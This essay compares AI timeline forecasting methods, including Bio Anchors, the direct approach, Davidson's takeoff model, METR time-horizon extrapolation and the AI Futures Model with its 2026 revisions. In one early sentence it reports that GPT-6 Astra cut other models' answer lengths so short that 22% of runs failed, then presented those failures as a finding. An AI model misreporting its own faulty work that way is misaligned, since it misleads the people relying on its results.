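AI models are more capable than people in many areas. They are better at mathematics than nearly everyone, and the list of tests on which they beat people keeps growing. Their results on ordinary office work are weaker. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the work by the standards they apply to colleagues (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and her colleagues would have rejected or revised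 all of the work if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models' successors did not meet the standard either.

The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a discovery about the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent it had tested, Claude Fable 5, produced work as good as a professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video editing. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out, so this weakness may not last long.

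A single number can't represent such an uneven set of abilities. Even the leading models have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Cannell foresaw some unevenness. He expected language models to do best at tasks that need broad knowledge, and robots to lag because they have to run on small, low-power chips. But he based those predictions on training data and hardware, and they don't follow from P.

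P predicts ability fairly well among models from the same period. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its test scores. On models whose compute it already knew, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is strong support for the idea that P predicts ability, but the models whose compute Epoch AI estimated this way can't be used as further evidence for it. Epoch AI also had to compare only models of similar efficiency, because newer ones get better scores from the same compute.

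The relationship is much weaker across periods. Epoch AI thinks that o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models, probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. Both are far better than GPT-4 at mathematics. P excludes any help that small models get from distillation.

Reasoning models create a further difficulty. A brain learns and thinks with the same computation, so its P includes both, while a network's P covers only training and not the computation it uses to answer questions. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more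 efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Ability still kept improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

Cannell can answer the charge that models with more than a human's P should already be AGI. He wrote in 2022 that many such models would fall short, because general intelligence also needs a suitable design, training and goals. That is reasonable, and nobody has built a generally human-level AI with less than 10^25 FLOP, so P may still be a necessary condition. But a necessary condition gives only the earliest date AGI is possible. The 75% forecast also needs an estimate of how long the software will take to catch up, which the table of brains does not provide.

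Cannell's dates have held up better than his reasoning. He started the human range in 2026 because he expected the first large projects to reach the human band then, but GPT-4 reached it four years earlier. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Given the actual growth in compute, his method would therefore have put human-level AI between about 2022 and 2027. If AGI arrives in 2030, his published forecast will have been right because he underestimated both the growth of compute and how much AGI would need beyond matching the brain's total.

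## Other models that replace the anchors

Cannell kept the comparison with the brain but changed the calculation. Other forecasters have tried to drop the comparison, or at least to make their forecast date depend less on it, and each has had to replace it with something else.

### Asking what 10^35 FLOP could build

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo imagines that computers become a trillion times faster in 2016. Researchers have the same ideas over the next five years that they had in reality, but DeepMind can use 10^35 FLOP on a StarCraft program instead of 10^23. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that somebody builds transformative AI by the end of 2020.

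The answer can be used directly in Bio Anchors, because it is the probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods. Cotra's distribution puts that probability at about 50%. Kokotajlo says 90%, and would say 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement and the chance that he had missed something.

He supports this with five things researchers could build. One is OmegaStar, an enlarged version of AlphaStar:

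1. Make AlphaStar's network ten million times larger, which is about the size of a human brain. Training it to play StarCraft at least as well as AlphaStar takes at most 10^30 FLOP.
2. Train it for as long on each of the 30,000 games in the online shop Steam, in the hope that it learns skills that carry over from one game to another. Kokotajlo puts the total at 10^34 FLOP, though 30,000 times 10^30 is 3×10^34.
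3. Spend the rest of the budget on predicting text, images and video, and on talking to people online.

Another design, Neuromorph, simulates a brain's neurons in some detail instead of using ordinary neural networks. This takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, so a simulated year requires up to 10^25 FLOP. The budget of 10^35 FLOP allows 10^10 such years, enough to try 100,000 variations on a scanned brain in each of 100,000 rounds and keep adjusting the ones that learn. A third design repeats evolution, but it would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's evolution anchor to fit within the budget.

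Kokotajlo challenges people with long timelines to explain how all five designs could fail. They could all fail for the same reason, so their chances of success aren't independent. If they were, and each design had an even chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But if there is a 30% chance that intelligence depends on something none of them would find, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 70%, however many designs there are. So the list is good evidence against the idea that one particular design must work, but much weaker evidence against Lin's "special sauce".

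One reviewer liked the post for asking what a given amount of compute could build, instead of the usual question of how much compute a given technology needs. Someone who asks the usual question may not notice that the same compute could build something better. That is a fair criticism of the anchors, which start with a brain-sized network or a repeat of evolution and then estimate the compute required.

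Kokotajlo calculates that somebody who answers 80% should have a median about ten years earlier than Cotra's, or roughly 2040. Nobody can run the experiment yet, because even if effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, it won't reach 10^35 FLOP until about 2031. Until then, the 90% is Kokotajlo's own judgement about hypothetical machines, some of which he chose to make the size of a brain.

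### Asking when a model's writing passes for a person's

Matthew Barnett and Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach" in 2023. They asked how much training a language model needs before long passages of its writing are hard to tell from a person's. If nobody could tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model could presumably do the paper-writing part of the scientist's job. The forecast then needs no estimate of the brain's computation and no horizon length.

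It works because the error in a scaling law has a second meaning. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its error falls towards a floor set by how unpredictable human writing really is. The part above the floor, ε, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is also the average evidence that each token of human text gives a perfect judge that a person wrote it. The judge adds up this evidence as it reads, so

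tokens needed to tell them apart ≈ ln(odds wanted) / ε

On the curve that DeepMind fitted in its Chinchilla study, ε is about 0.14 at GPT-4's training compute, and a judge who wants odds of ten to one needs only 17 tokens. At 10^35 FLOP, ε falls to about 0.0045 and the judge needs about 500. People are much worse judges. If a person needs 20 to 50 times as much text, a model trained with 10^35 FLOP could pass for human over 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, about the length of a research paper. Barnett's distribution for the compute requirement peaked near 10^35 FLOP.

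There are two reasons to expect the true requirement to be lower. A judge can identify a model by harmless habits, such as using a word slightly too often, so a model could be as good as a scientist long before it was indistinguishable from one. Imitating people is also probably not the most efficient way to make a model useful. Barnett therefore treated the result as an upper bound and centred his estimate on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, give or take about three orders of magnitude. In 2023 he thought transformative AI would probably arrive within about 15 years without delays, or in 20 to 30 years allowing for regulation and other delays.

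Like Cotra's estimate, this is only a soft upper bound. It extrapolates a curve by about ten orders of magnitude. At 10^35 FLOP, the same curve implies about 4×10^18 tokens of training text, far more than the internet contains. Writing also leaves out most of what a scientist does in a laboratory.

The figure is also very sensitive to the length of the passage. On the Chinchilla curve, ε is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is training compute, so a passage ten times as long needs about three million times the compute, or 6.5 orders of magnitude more. Changing the required length from a short article to a short book, or making the judge ten times sharper, therefore raises the requirement by nearly as much as the gap between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

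### Letting AI speed up the research

Tom Davidson, of Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's compute requirement but changed the path towards it. In Bio Anchors, algorithms and chips improve at rates that don't depend on how good AI has become. In Davidson's 2023 model, which Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten, AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI:

1. More effective compute produces AI that can automate more tasks.
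2. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs.
3. AI also does part of the work of designing algorithms and chips.
4. Both effects raise effective compute faster, which leads back to the first step.

Davidson measures the speed of this process by the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's tasks and AI that could do all of them. He first estimates the difference in effective compute between the two. Training the AI of the time took about 10^24 FLOP, and Bio Anchors gives a median of roughly 10^35 FLOP for human-level AI. The first figure is clearly too low for 20% of tasks, so Davidson adds three orders of magnitude to it, which leaves a gap of at most about nine. Other comparisons suggest a smaller gap. For example, a person of modest ability can do many jobs, and human brains differ in size by less than a factor of ten. He settles on a range of one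 to nine orders of magnitude, most likely about four.

An example that Alexander quotes shows why research could speed up so much at the end. If 20,000 people double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose it takes 100 times as much, or 4 million, by the time human-level AI arrives. A project that spent 10^32 FLOP over four months of training has about 10^25 FLOP/s of computing power. A tenth of that would run 100 million copies at 10^16 FLOP/s each, and they would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. (Davidson rounds this up to a month.)

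The copies may spend most of their time waiting, however, because chips take time to make and experiments take time to run. Davidson handles this with a standard formula from economics for how well one input can replace another. Its key parameter, ρ, is −0.5 in his model. If all tasks matter equally and AI does a fraction f of them infinitely fast while people do the rest at their old speed, the formula limits the overall speed-up to

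1 / (1 − f)^2

Automating 20% of tasks makes research at most 1.6 times faster, automating half makes it at most four times faster, and automating 90% makes it at most a hundred times faster. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when automation is nearly complete, although companies can move people to the remaining tasks before then.

Davidson's median date for AI that can do everything is 2043, compared with 2052 in Bio Anchors. In his model, going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about three years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a later survey of these methods, gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings and 2034 for GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI.

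The feedback loop makes the date earlier, but a large part of the forecast still comes from biology. When Alexander tried different settings, he found that a higher compute requirement gave a later date, but it was harder to find settings that removed the acceleration. He trusted the three-year figure more than the 2043 date, partly because he suspected that forecasters keep adjusting their inputs until the date looks reasonable. By the time he wrote, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. That was earlier than Davidson's date, even though his model started from hers and added a reason for faster progress.

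Davidson also guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, a date that looked too late within months. His model, like Cotra's, doesn't allow for a new method that makes the old compute requirement irrelevant, which was the possibility Yudkowsky cared about most.

### Extending the METR trend

A forecaster can avoid estimating a compute requirement by extending a trend in what AI can already do. METR's time horizon is the usual choice because it is expressed in hours of human work and has kept growing steadily. If the horizon doubles every d months, it reaches a required length H after

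d × log2(H / current horizon) months

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in January 2026. According to Redwood Research, the doubling time was around 210 days over the longer run, and by early 2026 some forecasters thought it had fallen to four months. The dates that follow depend on both d and H:

| Time horizon needed | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 4 months |
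|---|---|---|
| One working month | late 2028 | autumn 2027 |
| One working year | early 2031 | late 2028 |
| 100 working years | late 2034 | early 2031 |

Kokotajlo has wondered whether automating programming would require a horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, but the dates in the table differ by only seven years, compared with decades between Cotra's anchors. As long as the horizon keeps growing exponentially, a large error in the estimate of the required horizon changes the forecast date relatively little.

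The current horizon is also uncertain because it depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check than on METR's task set. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it estimates a horizon a half to a third as long as METR's. These two estimates differ by between five and six doublings, or about two years of progress at the faster rate.

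METR may also be unable to keep measuring the trend. Longer tasks cost more to design, and METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one for comparison. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring it by 2027, just when it would be most useful to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI at the AI Futures Project, a research group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. That December they released a model that combines the METR trend with a feedback loop like Davidson's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives their reason for dropping the brain, which is that tests of AI systems now provide better evidence about the compute requirement. The model has three stages:

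1. **Automating coding.** The forecaster fits METR's time horizon to effective compute and guesses what horizon would let AI replace a company's whole coding staff. That gives the effective compute for an "Automated Coder". The date depends on how fast chips, staff and AI assistance raise effective compute.
2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher, at which point it can do all AI research without people.
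3. **Self-improvement.** AI improves itself until it is far better than people at nearly everything, or until progress stalls for lack of compute.

The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved this to mid-2032 by hand, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, and put a 10% chance on dates after 2085. Kokotajlo's inputs gave 2029, which he moved to 2030.

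These dates were later than those of the model behind *AI 2027*, and most of the change did not come from new evidence about AI. In a typical run with Lifland's inputs, the arrival of a slightly stronger kind of AI coder moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI assistance speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for research getting harder as easy discoveries run out, and it contained a bug. Another year came from accounting for researchers' need for compute to run experiments, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from new estimates of other inputs.

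The most important guess is how quickly the doubling time of AI's time horizon shrinks. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date, so each doubling should take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. The doublings then add up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. If each doubling is only 2% shorter, the horizon takes nearly 17 years to become infinite.

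Kokotajlo found that assuming a plain exponential trend moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this one input can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight inputs instead of 33.

The trend had been getting steeper since 2024. Kokotajlo at first leaned against interpreting this as the bend he and Lifland expected, because other tests showed the same speed-up even though there was no theoretical reason for their trends to bend. He thought it was more likely caused by a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies couldn't keep up for long.

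The later stages have less data behind them. In a typical run with Lifland's inputs, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs, the doublings would get faster. Kokotajlo assumes that research taste improves more quickly with effective compute than Lifland does. According to the AI Futures Project, replacing just that number with Lifland's lengthens Kokotajlo's gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

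### Three revisions in 2026

In April, the forecasts moved to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for the Automated Coder of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland). Newly tested models had continued the fast trend, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, that cut alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. It also changes the target, which measurements of time horizons can't determine.

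By August the AI Futures Project considered that guess a serious weakness and doubted whether any finite time horizon amounted to full automation. It added two other ways of setting the compute requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. In a simple version, the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate, so

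months left = d × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months. These put full automation 21 months away, in about May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast now, the low end of a METR study and Kokotajlo's rough minimum, the date would be spring 2030. If it made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the date would be about September 2027. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its own study had attracted the programmers who benefit least.

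The required uplift is easier to guess than the required time horizon, but one of the AI Futures Project's readers questioned whether uplift measures the right thing, since a tool can make programmers 20 times faster and still achieve nothing without them. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift indicates how much is left. That is reasonable if the last tasks are like the earlier ones, but if a small part of the job needs abilities that AI lacks, uplift could stay high for years without AI fully automating the job. Other readers trusted revenue even less, since it can grow through marketing or financing while the models stay the same.

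The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. They said they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but might still have favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also already seen the output of the simple uplift formula.

The third revision, in November, was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given less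 than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

All of the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task will exist before 2028. They tried several ways of dating the first of these milestones:

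| What they extended | Date for AI that can replace all AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

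For the last row, Lifland and colleagues kept the model as it was and discarded every run that didn't show the acceleration METR had reported. With Kokotajlo's inputs, this removed over 96% of the runs. Doing this makes sense if the model's structure is right and the true input values just happened to be unlikely ones. But a result so improbable under the model is also evidence that the structure is wrong, and in that case the remaining runs aren't very reliable. They looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

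The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rows rely heavily on information about one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, takes the finding seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

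Davidson built his model to test whether a speedup in AI research compounds, and he re-examines that feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He concludes that AI can do more research than he had realised and is improving faster, so full automation is closer. A doubling of speed also rules out the view that a shortage of compute would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra AI labour. It doesn't rule out a shortage that begins to matter later, which he always considered more likely. Some better algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, as the Transformer did. He therefore raises his estimated chance of runaway progress only moderately.

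Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step, arguing that an AI that does AI research better than anyone may still lack the data to become good at other jobs. People with long timelines usually expect the delay there. METR studied only AI research, so its findings can't settle whether that delay will happen. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. His first point seems stronger to me, because the AI Futures Model treats general ability only roughly, as something that follows from ability at AI research.

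### Using only base rates

Davidson's earlier forecast, from 2021, used "semi-informative priors", which treat AI research as a series of attempts, each of which might succeed. He based them on facts such as when the field began and how fast it has grown, and left out how capable its systems are and how much compute they might need.

The simplest version starts in 1956, when AI became a field of research, and counts each year as one attempt. If f is the chance of success in the first year and there have been n failures since, the chance of success within the next m years is

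m / (m + n + 1/f − 1)

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession sets f at one half. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the formula gives a 55% chance of success by 2100. But Laplace's rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building a human-level machine in their first year, which is not credible. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research projects succeed and preferred a value of about 1/300, which gives a 4% chance by 2036 and an 18% chance by 2100.

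In other versions, each fixed percentage increase in the total research done, or in the compute used, counts as an attempt. Rapid growth then produces more attempts per year and raises the probability. Davidson's central estimates, which combine several versions, were about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The median is therefore after 2100, at least half a century later than Cotra's.

He meant these figures as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. They are useful against the claim that the chance of human-level AI in the next 15 years is negligible, because even this very sceptical method gives several percent. They leave out too much to serve as a forecast in 2026. After 70 failures, the yearly version gives a chance of about 0.3% for 2027, and it would give the same figure if AI still couldn't play chess.

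Epoch AI's review of timeline models includes ratings of how much its staff trust each one. Those ratings are also judgements, so a forecaster who averages the models still has to decide by intuition how much weight to give a base rate relative to a trend.

### What each method moves elsewhere

| Method | Unknown it removes | Unknown that takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve orders of magnitude | How to convert a brain into training compute | Whether imagined systems would be transformative |
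| Direct approach | The brain's computation and the horizon length | How long a passage must be, and how sharp the judge |
| Davidson's model | How fast research goes if AI doesn't help | How much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest |
| METR trend | The compute requirement | The time horizon that amounts to full automation |
| AI Futures Model | The effect of slower compute growth and AI assistance on that trend | How the trend bends, and how coding skill leads to other abilities |
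| Semi-informative priors | Everything about how AI works | The chance of success in the first attempt, and what counts as an attempt |

Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows R, the computing power that AGI needs at a given state of knowledge. Simply extending the METR trend doesn't require R. Neither does forecasting from base rates, but only because it leaves out nearly everything people have learned about AI. Kokotajlo's thought experiment and the direct approach estimate R by other means, while Davidson takes it from Cotra. The AI Futures Model still includes a compute requirement, but derives it from when a measured trend will reach a chosen level.

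An error of several orders of magnitude in the direct approach or in Cotra's anchors can move the forecast date by a decade or more. A wrong guess about the time horizon, anywhere between one month and 100 years, moves it by three to six years if growth stays exponential. The uncertainty is larger if the trend can depart from exponential growth. It is larger still in forecasts of transformative AI, because none of the milestones in the AI Futures Model requires the economy to grow ten times faster.

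Forecasts based on trends in ability can also be checked sooner. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) recalls that Cotra forecast METR's time horizon in mid-January and could see by early March that she had been too conservative. Her estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI had gone six years without a comparable test. But the quick test applies only to the trend, so a model could predict every new time horizon correctly and still be wrong about how long the horizon must be before a company can do without its programmers.

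## The record of brain-based forecasts up to 2026

Forecasters were comparing computers with brains decades before Cotra did, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. Moravec made the best-known early forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He studied how much computation the retina does, because neuroscientists understood it better than the rest of the brain, and used that to estimate 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. From the trend in computer speeds, he projected that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI at around the same time.

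Moravec was right about the computers, which arrived in 2008 according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. But human-level AI didn't follow, and Moravec had already changed his date by then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists his later forecast with those of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind. All three relied on the brain's operations per second, whereas Cotra counted the computation needed for training.

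| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | about 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil | about 2000 | late 2020s | nearly 30 |
| Legg | about 2000 | late 2020s | nearly 30 |
| Cotra | 2020 | about 2050 | 30 |

### Platt's law

Charles Platt observed that people always forecast strong AI thirty years from the time they are writing. The writer Vernor Vinge cited this "law" in a 1993 speech to NASA, in which he also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky uses it against Cotra, whose 2020 median was exactly thirty years away. His character says he had been wondering which adjustable inputs allowed her model to produce a number already determined by psychology. If forecasters arrive at thirty years whatever their evidence, their forecasts reflect only what sounds reasonable to them and provide no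 information about AI.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Platt's law fits the data only loosely. Matthew Barnett had collected past forecasts and thought they fit well enough for a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought a trend line through the same data would not be very close to Platt's and would have predicted a later date than Cotra's. He also pointed out that her report hadn't led everyone to the same forecast. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew who had read the report put theirs at 15 years or less.

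Both sides can find support in the forecasts in the table. The forecasts average about thirty years but range from 22 to 41, and Moravec made both the shortest and the longest.

Karnofsky accepts the milder complaint that forecasters have been saying "a few decades" for a suspiciously long time, but replies that it has been a good answer. Moravec was trying to date a technology that nobody had a plan for building, and the usual alternative in 1988 was to assume that it was too far off to think about. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and he found Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive even when judged against that date. He inferred that Yudkowsky's median was between 2025 and 2040, which would make Moravec's forecast closer still.

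This is a fair defence of taking AI seriously in 1988, but it gives the method little support. Somebody who had guessed 2010 without studying the retina would deserve the same credit. Moravec's second forecast also weakens the case for the method, because he and Kurzweil used the same approach at almost the same time and got dates more than a decade apart. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, Kurzweil and Legg will have come closer than Cotra, who used a much more careful model, and it will be hard to tell how much of that was luck.

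Cotra's forecasts no longer fit Platt's law. Her median date was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 years away in 2022, and by 2026 she expected AI better than the best human experts within about a decade.

### Crox's comparison

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's, with newer measurements from Epoch AI. Alexander uses this comparison on Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's date was too late. The table shows Crox's figures beside the average growth that Cotra's inputs imply for the 2020s, all as yearly multiples.

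| Input | Cotra | Epoch AI's figures, as Crox used them |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 2.1 | about 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Physical training compute | 2.8 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | about 12 |

Alexander's totals are slightly lower. He estimates that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold. He also lists the length of training runs as a separate input, which Cotra and Davidson had ignored.

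He uses 3.6 both for the actual growth in physical compute and for the growth in effective compute that he says Cotra and Davidson expected. The second use is about right for Cotra. Her projected spending rises from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $5.7 billion in 2030, or 2.04 times a year, and multiplying by 1.32 for cheaper computation and 1.3 for better algorithms gives 3.5. For Davidson, the number is probably a copying error, because Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times a year.

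With the actual growth rate, the simplified formula gives

2020 + 9.5 / log10(10.7) = 2020 + 9.5 / 1.03 ≈ 2029

instead of 2037. Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra very close, and the formula agrees. Changing only that input raises growth to 8.3 times a year and gives 2030. Changing only physical compute gives 2034.

If spending kept growing by a factor of 2.8 a year from GPT-3's level, the 2029 training run would cost about $60 billion, which is below Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP. Her limits on algorithmic progress are more of an obstacle, since she allowed only two to five orders of magnitude of total improvement, depending on the anchor. Improving threefold each year would add up to 4.4 orders of magnitude by 2029, so anyone who corrects the rate may also have to raise the limit.

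The 2029 date is also based on the medium-horizon anchor alone. In Cotra's full model, the probability reaches 50% in 2052, when effective compute would be roughly 10^36 FLOP at her growth rates. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year instead, it reaches that level in about 2032, or 2033 if her spending ceiling applies. The corrected model therefore gives a date in the early 2030s, provided that growth continues and algorithms have room to improve.

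### What Crox changed besides growth

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but leaves out a second change that Crox made. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32.

Crox based the new requirement on the abilities of existing AI systems, not on biology. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and estimated that they had taken around 10^27 FLOP of effective compute to train. Davidson's model has a gap of about six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at 2×10^32 FLOP. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support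 with data. Assuming 1% or 10% instead, along with other pessimistic or optimistic inputs, gave dates from 2026 to about 2035.

So the 2030 date that Alexander cites supports the anchors less than he suggests. About half of the improvement came from dropping the requirement that Davidson had taken from Bio Anchors and instead extrapolating from what AI could already do. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor gives a similar date without that change, but mainly because its requirement of 10^33 FLOP is a thousand times lower than the one in Davidson's model.

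### Whether the correction rescues the model

Alexander is impressed that correcting two inputs, or even one, would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. He calls the history of Bio Anchors "a white pill for forecasting", or a reason for optimism about forecasting. He also says that the headline date was wrong, and that the model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as most forecasters now expect.

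The LessWrong critic rejects this, arguing that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was bad while Yudkowsky's was much better. A commenter who defended Cotra replied that her mistake did not undermine the method. Another commenter had faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2015, when they were asked to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later. They found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. In their report, they explained this and described how to respond to different events, without giving a number.

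A comment under the critic's post, evidently by Yudkowsky, tells of a retired engineer who fixes a machine with one chalk mark and charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. He likens producing a 169-page report, which he thinks any bureaucracy can do, to making the mark, and says the hard part is getting the right answer. In December 2025 he had summarised his original reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing the direction of the error, her date was too late.

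Correcting the growth rates is a fair test of part of the model. Epoch AI measured them without knowing when transformative AI would arrive, so nobody chose them to produce a forecast of 2030. If Cotra had known these rates in 2020, her model would have produced a bold forecast that many people would now find reasonable. This supports her decision to measure progress in effective compute.

The correction can't test the compute requirement, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. It shows only that the corrected date agrees with other people's current expectations, and some of those people, including Kokotajlo, formed their views partly by adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet. The critic's verdict has the same weakness. The 2050 date now looks much too late, but it is too early to say that 2030 was right.

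A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's date in advance. In the commenter's view, if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted another input until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do, not of dishonesty.

Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom to choose, because Hernandez and Brown's was essentially the only study available and even rounding their rate up would have left her forecast far too late. The formula only partly supports him. Halving the compute requirement every 12 months, somewhat faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, moves the date from 2037 to 2033. The commenter also pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timelines in about five ways, none of which was simply to assume faster algorithmic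 progress. She could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways, so social pressure could have affected the result, though this doesn't show that it did.

### How the critics did

Yudkowsky correctly predicted the direction of Cotra's error but was wrong about an important reason for it. In 2021 he guessed that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to brain size and trained with the methods of the time, would level off "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He expected it to perform roughly as GPT-4 would, but not much better. Models have since gone far past GPT-4. Reasoning models account for much of this progress, and he could argue that their training goes beyond what he described. But models without reasoning have also kept improving, according to Epoch AI's index.

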